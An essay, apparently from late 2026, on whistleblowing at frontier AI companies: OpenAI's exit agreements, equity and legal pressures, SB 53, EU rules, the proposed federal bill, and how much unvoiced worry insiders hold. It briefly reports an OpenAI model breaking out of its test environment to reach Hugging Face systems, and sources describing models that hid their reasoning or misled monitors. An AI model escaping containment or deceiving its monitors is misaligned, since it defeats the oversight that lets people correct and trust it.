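Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful AI. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, describes what followed. He announced his departure on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, but did not mention OpenAI's exit agreement. In a comment there on 11 May, he said he had refused to sign it and had given up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million.

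Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise OpenAI by refusing the second contract, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets. He wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in *Vox*. It banned criticism for life, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists" broke it. Piper also reported that the papers staff received on joining required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. That phrase usually means only that both sides give up legal claims, but this release was a long contract with a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the occasional sales that were their only chance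 to turn equity into cash.

Because signers could not mention the agreement, people about to leave could not learn from earlier leavers what OpenAI would ask of them. One LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. In terms of the threshold model, OpenAI had increased the penalty for speaking first for everyone who left, and this penalty came to light only because someone was willing to risk most of his savings to reveal it.

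OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. A few days later *Vox* published company documents, including one from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI sweeping powers over staff equity. He may have signed it without reading every clause.

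OpenAI then told current and former staff that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. AIWI knows of five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Others may have been released too and see no reason to announce it.

If Altman's statement is correct, the company never carried out its threat. People kept quiet anyway, as Zelda Perkins did when she wrongly believed she could be jailed for breaking her agreement.

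### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 OpenAI insiders filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices financial markets, and on 1 July they wrote to its chair. Their main allegations, as listed by Nicodemus in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, were that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting breaches of securities law, made them give up SEC whistleblower rewards, and required them to tell OpenAI about any contact with regulators. Perkins's agreement had contained a similar term about giving evidence.

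The insiders' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. Neither the newspaper nor AIWI could establish whether the SEC opened an investigation, and no public outcome is known. That July, five senators asked Altman for assurances. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to him separately on 1 August, concerned that the agreements might be stopping staff from going to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

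The insiders' complaint was about OpenAI's contracts, not about dangerous AI. An SEC rule forbids companies from hindering people who want to report to the agency, so the insiders could argue that OpenAI had broken that rule. They had no comparable rule to cite about the technology itself.

### Which restrictions remain in 2026

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had used non-disparagement terms in its own severance agreements. In July 2024, after people began discussing this in public, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms and that anyone who had signed them could say that they had.

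The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compiles the best public comparison of companies, the AI Safety Index. One of the index's measures is whether a company has stated that its NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety problems. AIWI gives the scores as of January 2026.

| Company | Score out of 10 | Other public commitments |
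| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 10 | No non-disparagement terms in standard exit agreements; has promised to publish its whistleblowing policy |
| OpenAI | 7 | No non-disparagement terms in standard exit agreements; has published its whistleblowing policy |
| Google | 7 | None listed |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | 0 | None listed |

These scores measure what companies have said publicly, which may differ from what their contracts contain. Meta and xAI scored zero, so their employees have no public promise to point to, though this doesn't show that either company silences anyone. OpenAI's published policy forbids retaliation and states that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI doubts whether that promise is legally binding, and thinks the policy doesn't clearly separate investigations from the company's lawyers and executives.

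The standard paperwork at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer includes a lifelong ban on criticism, but the duty of confidentiality that comes with the job remains. OpenAI's reversal was a voluntary promise and changed no law, so other companies could still write terms like the ones it dropped.

### Equity that hasn't vested

Employees who leave or lose their jobs stop earning their unvested equity, so a company does not need a special clause to take it away. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

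Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 in salary and another $280,000 in equity each year, and has three years of equity still to vest. Her employer fires her illegally for reporting a danger, and she is out of work for a year. She loses $280,000 in salary and $840,000 in equity, or $1.12 million in all. Some whistleblower laws award double back pay, but if a court counts only her salary as back pay, she receives $560,000, half of what she lost. If the equity has tripled in value since the company granted it, her loss is $2.8 million and the award covers a fifth of it.

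A court might include the equity in damages, but Gitau and colleagues find little settled law on this. One court recently held that stock options are not wages. The uncertainty affects senior staff most, because they have the most equity, and they are often best placed to notice a serious problem.

Equity also gives employees a reason to hope the company does well. A warning that delays a product could reduce the value of their own savings and their colleagues'. This can affect their judgement as well as their willingness to speak. Someone whose wealth depends on a system being safe may sincerely come to believe that it is.

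Many people at frontier AI companies are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. If they lose their jobs, they may have to leave the country, and may also lose years of progress towards permanent residence.

### Fear for future jobs

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher who alienates even a few employers may have nowhere left to work on them. Some insiders have told campaigners that they expect subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, if they complain. It would be hard to prove that such consequences were retaliation, and the same is true of some dismissals. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections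 and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firing may still have discouraged colleagues who were thinking of raising objections.

The careers of those who spoke out in 2024 are more encouraging. Kokotajlo now runs a research organisation, the AI Futures Project. In the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, insiders asked for freedom to raise concerns, and seven of them signed by name. Two of those seven, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, and a third, Neel Nanda, still leads a team at Google DeepMind. Criticising one frontier company evidently did not shut them out of the others. But these are well-known researchers with scarce skills, and they may have spoken partly because they expected to find work afterwards.

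AIWI has also compiled a file of 22 cases from AI and big technology companies, chosen from more than 70. In the six cases where the insider is known by name, AIWI found that the insiders suffered very different personal consequences.

- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which then placed him under surveillance and imposed sanctions on him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but has not found another job.
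- Timnit Gebru, who led research on AI ethics at Google, lost her position in 2020 after executives blocked a paper on the risks of language models. She says that Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation.
- Jack Poulson spent about a month asking for answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned. Google later ended the project.
- Shane Jones told US regulators and senators that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market and updated some of its safety features.

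The other two are Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm its products caused. Three of the six later founded organisations that scrutinise AI, and one still works for the company he or she complained about. All six raised the problem internally first, and in every case the company changed something afterwards.

I don't think that last finding shows that speaking up usually works. AIWI looked for public cases, and a complaint that changed nothing is much less likely to become public or be noticed by a researcher. The file may also understate the harm to people who speak up, because it would not include someone who complained to a manager and quietly lost their job. Only two or three of the cases concern companies that were at the frontier of AI at the time.

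The remaining 16 cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, reached the public through journalists who did not name their sources. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If even a few of those sources would have spoken openly in a safer job, the pattern suggests that people want to disclose what they know but think it is too risky to attach their names.

Anonymity has become harder to rely on. One of the 16 cases is a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and internal messages. The team used it to check news stories based on leaks against these records and find out which employees had seen the leaked information. Knowing that such a tool exists is enough to deter staff, even if it doesn't identify the right person.

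### Loyalty and influence inside

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and most of the staff threatened to quit unless he returned, which he did within five days. Their unity may have come from loyalty to their leaders, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Altman's return also protected equity worth millions of dollars to employees. No study separates the two motives. An employee with doubts would have felt both pressures, since speaking out could look like betraying friends and would also threaten their savings.

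Other people stay silent because they think they can do more good that way. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued that working there reduced the danger from AI through research and influence on the company's decisions. The researcher considered public statements a small part of that effect and saw little sense in risking the rest to make them.

The wish to keep influence inside a company can keep people quiet even where nobody would punish them for speaking. Imagine a researcher who thinks she has a 10% chance of stopping a dangerous release by arguing against it in meetings. If she goes public alone, she expects to lose her place in those meetings and puts the chance at 5%. If ten colleagues have already gone public, she thinks joining them would raise it to 30%. Her threshold for going public is therefore somewhere between one and ten colleagues.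 Because it depends entirely on her estimate of what works, a law against retaliation wouldn't lower it.

Another participant disputed the premise, arguing that companies use the presence of safety researchers to justify a dangerous race, so the researchers' silence helps mislead the public. He suggested that politicians might finally take notice if all the safety researchers resigned and gave the danger as their reason. The DeepMind researcher doubted this, because companies could present other employees' work on making models follow instructions as safety research, and few of those employees would quit.

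The disagreement is about how much influence safety staff have, which outsiders can hardly measure. Insiders may not judge it well either. Believing that their influence is large gives them a reason to stay, as do a high salary and good colleagues, which makes it difficult for anyone to know how much of the belief rests on evidence.

### Permission to speak to the press

The same researcher described how companies control what their staff say to journalists and on podcasts. Practice varies, he said, but large companies generally give permission to speak only to people they trust not to produce an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast before its release. Podcast makers want to interview other employees, so they have a reason not to annoy the company.

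Someone who ignores this would probably lose permission to give interviews rather than their job. He thought dismissal became a real possibility only if an employee repeatedly gave inflammatory interviews against instructions, and that a provocative social media post was less serious than an unauthorised interview. His own approach was to say only true things and avoid subjects where he had nothing useful to say. Technical language also helps, because "self-exfiltration" makes a duller headline than a model escaping from its data centre.

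The DeepMind researcher saw this as ordinary corporate caution, though that was only his understanding of it. The other participant pointed out that at least one Anthropic researcher seemed able to publicly call for a halt and keep his job. The DeepMind researcher accepted that people who heard him on a podcast might draw wrong conclusions about what he believed.

This is the milder kind of preference falsification, but it can still mislead listeners. If a hundred researchers give careful interviews about promising technical work and leave out their fears, each will hear ninety-nine others who sound fairly calm. Pluralistic ignorance begins this way, even though no one has lied.

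### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. The most valuable of these is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to develop it, and can remove its safeguards. A criminal group or a hostile government could then use it for attacks. Details of how a company guards its weights, or of which questions make a model give dangerous answers, would help the same people.

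Training methods are trade secrets, and a company would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on research if any employee could pass the results to a competitor. A leak could even increase the danger that worried the employee, by helping less careful developers catch up. An engineer who sees only part of a large project may also think a test was skipped when another team has already run it, and nobody can take back a disclosure once it is on the internet.

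These arguments support a narrow duty to protect technical secrets, but not a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets or a rule against taking a concern to a regulator who will keep it confidential.

Even a narrow duty of confidentiality can make a warning sound empty. When insiders went public in June 2024, Platformer found their charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in *The New York Times* was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer thought confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

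An insider who can't describe the evidence takes nearly the same risk as one who can, but persuades far fewer people. In the earlier calculation, one strong report raised a sceptical listener's belief from 20% to 56%. Suppose the same listener puts the chance that an AI company is careless at 20%, then hears a general warning that is one and a half times as likely if the company is careless as if it isn't. The listener's estimate rises only to 27%.

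### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower law protects people who report that someone has broken the law. Releasing a model that its own makers consider dangerous may be legal, so an employee who warns about it may not be protected.

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but only from government employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, staff at publicly traded companies may be protected if they report fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. Most state laws also protect staff only if they report a breach of the law, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

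An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests recently broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isn't clear that any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency. The employee would first have had to work out which law the company was about to break.

Congress has usually addressed gaps in whistleblower protection one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. The Wall Street law came after the financial crisis, and supporters of an AI law hope to pass it before a crisis happens.

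### California, Europe and the federal bill

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law to protect people who warn about AI dangers. European protection followed in August. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill Grassley introduced that May with senators from both parties, would go further than SB 53 in several ways but is not law. The table draws on FindLaw's copy of SB 53, the text of the bill, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the European rules.

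| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, perhaps later in some countries | Not law |
| Who | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and contractors |
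| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues | Internal channels and authorities, including the EU's AI Office | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

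SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but only catastrophic risks, which must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The definition in Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes a model that evades its developer's control, but excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. This part of the law would therefore not help an engineer worried about legal military use of a model.

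The definition of who may report is narrow too. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, but only staff "responsible for" risk are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how many staff that phrase covers. A member of a safety team presumably qualifies, while an engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

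Under the law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company for each violation. Staff who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must also let staff who work on risk report anonymously inside the company, and must give directors a summary every quarter.

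Europe instead began by placing legal duties on the companies. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A danger that would be lawful in most of the United States may therefore be a breach that an employee can report. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

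The AI Office also runs an online tool that lets people with a professional connection to a model's maker report anonymously and answer follow-up questions (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office should tell them what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but AIWI warns that protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. Most staff at the leading companies work in the United States, so the European system offers them little beyond confidentiality.

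The federal bill would close much of the American gap. It would cover every employee and contractor, and its protections would not depend on a catastrophe. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay double back pay with interest. No contract could waive these rights, so a company could not use an NDA to punish someone for a report the bill protects, or force the dispute into private arbitration.

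Gitau and colleagues support the bill but criticise its wording. It protects a report about a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", and a company could call almost any response appropriate. The bill does not mention equity or visas, and it leaves out researchers at independent organisations who test models before release. It would punish retaliation but would not forbid companies from writing agreements that scare people. Even a clause that no court would enforce could therefore keep engineers silent, as one did the three women in the earlier example.

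By May 2026 the Senate had done nothing with the whistleblower bill beyond sending it to a committee a year earlier, according to BillTrack50. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of a vote. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three other serious bills on frontier AI, all still proposals. If the whistleblower bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, senators will have to introduce it again.

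Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who talks to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues want protection for public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which they say would be new in the United States. A confidential report may be the best way to handle a single dangerous model, because a regulator can demand evidence that a journalist can't. But colleagues who share the worry will not know that anyone has reported it, so ten engineers could each write to the attorney general in the same week and still think the other nine were unconcerned.

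## How much unvoiced worry is there inside AI companies?

A disclosure cascade needs people who are worried but have not said so, and there can be few of them even where worry is common. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 researchers at one company think its work is dangerous, and 500 of them have already said so in public. At most 100 are left to join a cascade. At a second company, only 300 are worried, but none of them has spoken. A visitor would hear far more worry at the first company, although three times as many people could still come forward at the second.

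### What an insider might be holding back

An employee may believe that advanced AI is dangerous without accusing their employer of anything. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

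Other employees believe that their company is acting wrongly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Researchers interviewed for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) thought the leading companies were too focused on racing each other while safety fell behind.

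An employee may also know a specific fact that the company has not disclosed, for example that a team skipped a test. A regulator could do more with such a fact than with a general fear, and confidentiality agreements cover it most clearly. The person who knows it may not be worried. An engineer might see a model escape from its test environment, treat it as an ordinary bug and never think to report it.

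Companies and employees can disagree about whether a firing punishes criticism or protects information. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Evidence about one of these things is of little use for judging the others. Even if 90% of a company's staff feared AI, there might be nobody there who knew anything the public didn't.

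### What insiders said in September 2026

Coxon made the most direct claim about hidden concern. In his resignation post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press. "I hear the same people express fear privately," he wrote. He then told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). If he is right, the public restraint he describes is a mild form of preference falsification.

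He was in a good position to know, having spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported his account. Benton called it "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

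But Coxon could only report what people had said to him. He was worried enough to resign, so he had probably spent more time than most with worried colleagues, and they may have confided in him because they knew he would sympathise. He was also urging researchers at other companies to demand change, which gave him a reason to tell them that they were not alone. The three colleagues who backed him all work on safety, a field that attracts people who are already worried. They confirmed that people at AI companies think AI could kill everyone, which is easier to confirm than his claim that senior people tell journalists one thing and their friends another.

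One of Coxon's own remarks is evidence against there being much hidden worry at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that staff there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, many people at OpenAI who seem calm are not hiding worry.

Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This would matter a great deal for a cascade, because junior staff look to senior staff to judge how bad things are. If senior people are the most worried but soften what they say in public, everyone below them will underestimate the concern.

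Marks was giving an impression, though, and it could be wrong. Suppose half of the senior staff and half of the junior staff are worried. Senior people are harder to replace and tend to have more savings, so perhaps 80% of the worried ones tell Marks, while only 40% of the worried juniors do. He would hear worry from 40% of senior staff and 20% of junior staff, and would conclude that concern rises with rank when it does not. Even if the pattern is real, senior staff may worry more because they see more, or because many of them joined the field early, when few people except the worried took powerful AI seriously. Only the first explanation would give outsiders a reason to take the senior staff's fear as evidence of danger.

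Two months later, by contrast, employees of several frontier companies told Mills (2026), writing for *Scoop*, that they felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Senior researchers may worry more than the executives above them. Or the executives may be worried and their staff can't tell, which would be an example of pluralistic ignorance.

CNN published interviews with anonymous insiders on 16 September, and Slashdot quotes them at length. An employee of one leading AI company said that fear of what AI could do to humanity kept them awake at night. A researcher who had recently left a different company said the subject often came up at parties in Silicon Valley, and that most people in that community would see some chance of AI killing everyone. "Some chance" could mean one in two or one in a thousand. Parties are also a poor sample, since people who dismiss the idea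 may go to different ones. The interviews have a similar problem, because a reporter writing about frightened engineers will look for them.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why insiders were speaking at that moment. Some said they expected to lose their leverage as AI took over more of the work of building AI, because a company that can replace its researchers with models has less reason to listen to them. Being believed therefore does less good the longer an employee waits, so people with the same fears as the year before might decide to speak now. A sudden rise in warnings would then be a sign that staff were running out of time to influence their companies, and not necessarily that more of them had become worried.

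Mills had the most sources, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources also described incidents in internal tests, including models that hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Without the names of the models or details of the tests, outsiders cannot check these accounts. The sources also don't establish how many employees share these doubts at companies with thousands of staff.

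### What surveys can add

There seems to be no published survey that compares what staff at a frontier AI company think privately with what they are willing to say in public. Such a survey could reach people who would never call a journalist.

Anthropic's staff survey comes closest to answering this question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic staff with those of US adults. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about theirs.

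Most of the staff who answered expect very capable AI within a few years. That expectation underlies most fears of catastrophe, but also most hopes for AI, since a Nobel-level discovery could be a cure for a disease. The survey's main findings concern capabilities, productivity, jobs and unemployment. They don't show how many employees fear a catastrophe or think Anthropic is behaving badly, and employees with doubts about the company might not share them in a survey it runs.

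The staff were at least willing to link their own product to an unwelcome result. Those who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, as US workers did. This is only weak evidence of candour, because Anthropic's leaders have said much the same in public and staff don't risk their careers by agreeing with them.

General surveys of AI researchers extend far beyond frontier companies. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports on surveys of AI experts and 5,410 US adults in 2024. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In an interview with Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam described an equally wide gap between a fearful public and optimistic insiders.

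Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone in the field is secretly terrified, but they are compatible with a good deal of fear. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of making life much better and a 10% chance of killing everyone could honestly answer that they expect a positive effect. The experts also answered two years before the events of autumn 2026.

The research group AI Impacts had asked about extinction directly. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Nolan reports that in 2022 the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, but the figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. The second figure shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only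 one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different groups answered the two questions, and the difference shows how much such numbers depend on wording and chance.

Still, these researchers had little reason to hide their views in a survey, and their answers are not far from the figure Hubinger gave under his own name. If people at frontier companies were much more afraid of AI than they admit, one might expect a larger gap between confidential and public estimates. The comparison is rough, since most of the researchers surveyed did not work at frontier companies.

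### How much is left to reveal?

Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, accepts in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of people at the leading companies share his views, though Lambert is not sure they are a majority. He considers complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. He also thinks that many employees, especially at Anthropic, have lost touch with the outside world and that this distorts their forecasts.

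If Lambert is right about the atmosphere at Anthropic, some people there may be exaggerating their fear. In Kuran's model, people gain reputation by expressing the dominant view, and among people who talk about extinction over lunch that view may be alarm. A researcher who finds such talk overblown might go along with it and keep the doubt private. Coxon would then have overestimated the fear around him because people hid their doubts, much as a newcomer to Hollywood might once have underestimated harassment because people kept quiet about it.

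In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A company may well benefit if people think its product is powerful enough to end the world. But this is a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up his equity, and his former colleagues strongly deny this explanation. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared.

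Thomas said this publicly while still employed, which points to a different reason to expect a small cascade, namely that much of the fear is already public. By March 2024, a government-commissioned report had described serious safety concerns among staff at leading AI companies (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described public warnings in February 2026 from experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. By September, more than 1,300 employees had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reported that the head of Anthropic also thought something terrifying could happen within months. An engineer who says the same thing after a chief executive has said it discloses almost nothing.

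AI insiders voice fear of extinction more openly than they criticize their employers or reveal undisclosed facts. Hubinger, Marks and Thomas expressed that fear under their own names while working at Anthropic, whereas the people who told Mills that executives might choose profit over safety, or who described what happened in internal tests, stayed anonymous. This suggests that most of the concern still hidden is about how companies behave and what they know. But Hubinger also wrote openly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people, which is close to a criticism of the company, and reporters often offer anonymity to people who would have spoken without it.

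Nearly all of Coxon's best-known supporters also work at Anthropic, where the chief executive had said similar things. Much less is known about companies such as xAI. Staff there may worry less or have more to fear from speaking, and their silence would look the same in either case.

### How to measure an opinion that people hide

Social scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hold an opinion without finding out who holds it. Participants say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

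Suppose a researcher divides 400 engineers at random into two groups of 200. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I prefer to work at night" and "I have lived in more than three cities". The second group sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "My company is taking risks that it should not take."

| Group | Statements on the list | Total number of agreements | Average per engineer |
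| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 200 engineers | 4 | 380 | 1.9 |
| Second 200 engineers | 5 | 460 | 2.3 |

Because the groups were assigned at random, both should agree with the four harmless statements about equally often. The 80 extra agreements must therefore come from the fifth statement, so about 80 of the 200 engineers who saw it, or 40%, think their company is taking risks that it shouldn't. An engineer who answers "three" doesn't reveal which statements they agree with, because it could be any three of the five.

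The researcher then asks the first group about the fifth statement directly, with their names attached, and 30 of the 200 (15%) agree. The difference of 25 percentage points is an estimate of the share of engineers who hold the opinion but won't admit to it.

The method protects people by adding noise, which makes the estimate imprecise. If the engineers' answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error on the 40% is roughly 20 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. With 1,334 people, the number in Anthropic's survey, the margin would shrink to about 11 points.

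The researcher should choose the harmless statements so that hardly anybody would accept all four or reject all four, because an engineer who agrees with all five statements reveals her concern. The fifth statement must also not change how people respond to the other four. An engineer who is alarmed to see it might report a low number to be safe, and the experiment would then underestimate the hidden concern.

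The same experiment could detect exaggerated fear. If 70% of a company's staff said under their own names that AI might kill everyone, but a list experiment estimated that only 50% believed it, some of them would be claiming a fear they did not feel. A researcher could also replace the fifth statement with "I would criticise my company publicly if ten colleagues had done so." This would give a rough idea of people's thresholds, so far as they know them.

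List experiments are much worse at finding undisclosed facts, because few people are likely to know any one of them. Suppose 3% of staff know about a serious safety failure that their company has kept secret. With a margin of error of 11 points, a researcher could not tell 3% from zero. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 68,000 people, but a single engineer with the test results could show that the failure happened.

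## What happened when AI insiders spoke publicly between 2024 and 2026?

The AI insiders who drew the most attention between 2024 and 2026 mostly offered opinions, though an engineer with test results could settle a question that no survey can. Most of them spoke in groups. The table compares three open letters and a resignation.

| Episode | Who spoke | How many were anonymous | What they risked | What followed |
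| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 6 | Jobs, unvested equity, a lawsuit over confidentiality | OpenAI praised debate and pointed to its hotline |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | More than 450 staff of Google and OpenAI, later nearly 1,000 | About half | Their standing with employers that wanted military work | OpenAI's chief executive promised the limits they wanted, but talks with the Pentagon reportedly went on |
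| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 staff of frontier companies on the first day, later more than 1,300 | None | Little, at companies whose leaders agreed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter the same day |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One researcher, then several colleagues | None | Coxon gave up his job and unvested equity | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress |

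The July 2026 letter had about a hundred times as many signers as the June 2024 letter, and the share who hid their names fell from almost half to none. But the groups were saying different things, and by July 2026 the signers wanted something that their own chief executives were willing to support, so the change doesn't establish that people lost their fear as others spoke.

### Thirteen people demand a right to warn

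"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared in June 2024, weeks after OpenAI had stopped threatening to take equity from departing staff who would not promise silence. According to Platformer, eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind.

The signers wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported. They made four demands, which appear in the full text that VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed. Companies should:

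- stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support "a culture of open criticism"
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed"

The last demand went furthest. A company that accepted it would have to keep employing someone who had given its secrets to a newspaper, if that person had tried the official channels first. American law still does not require this of any AI company.

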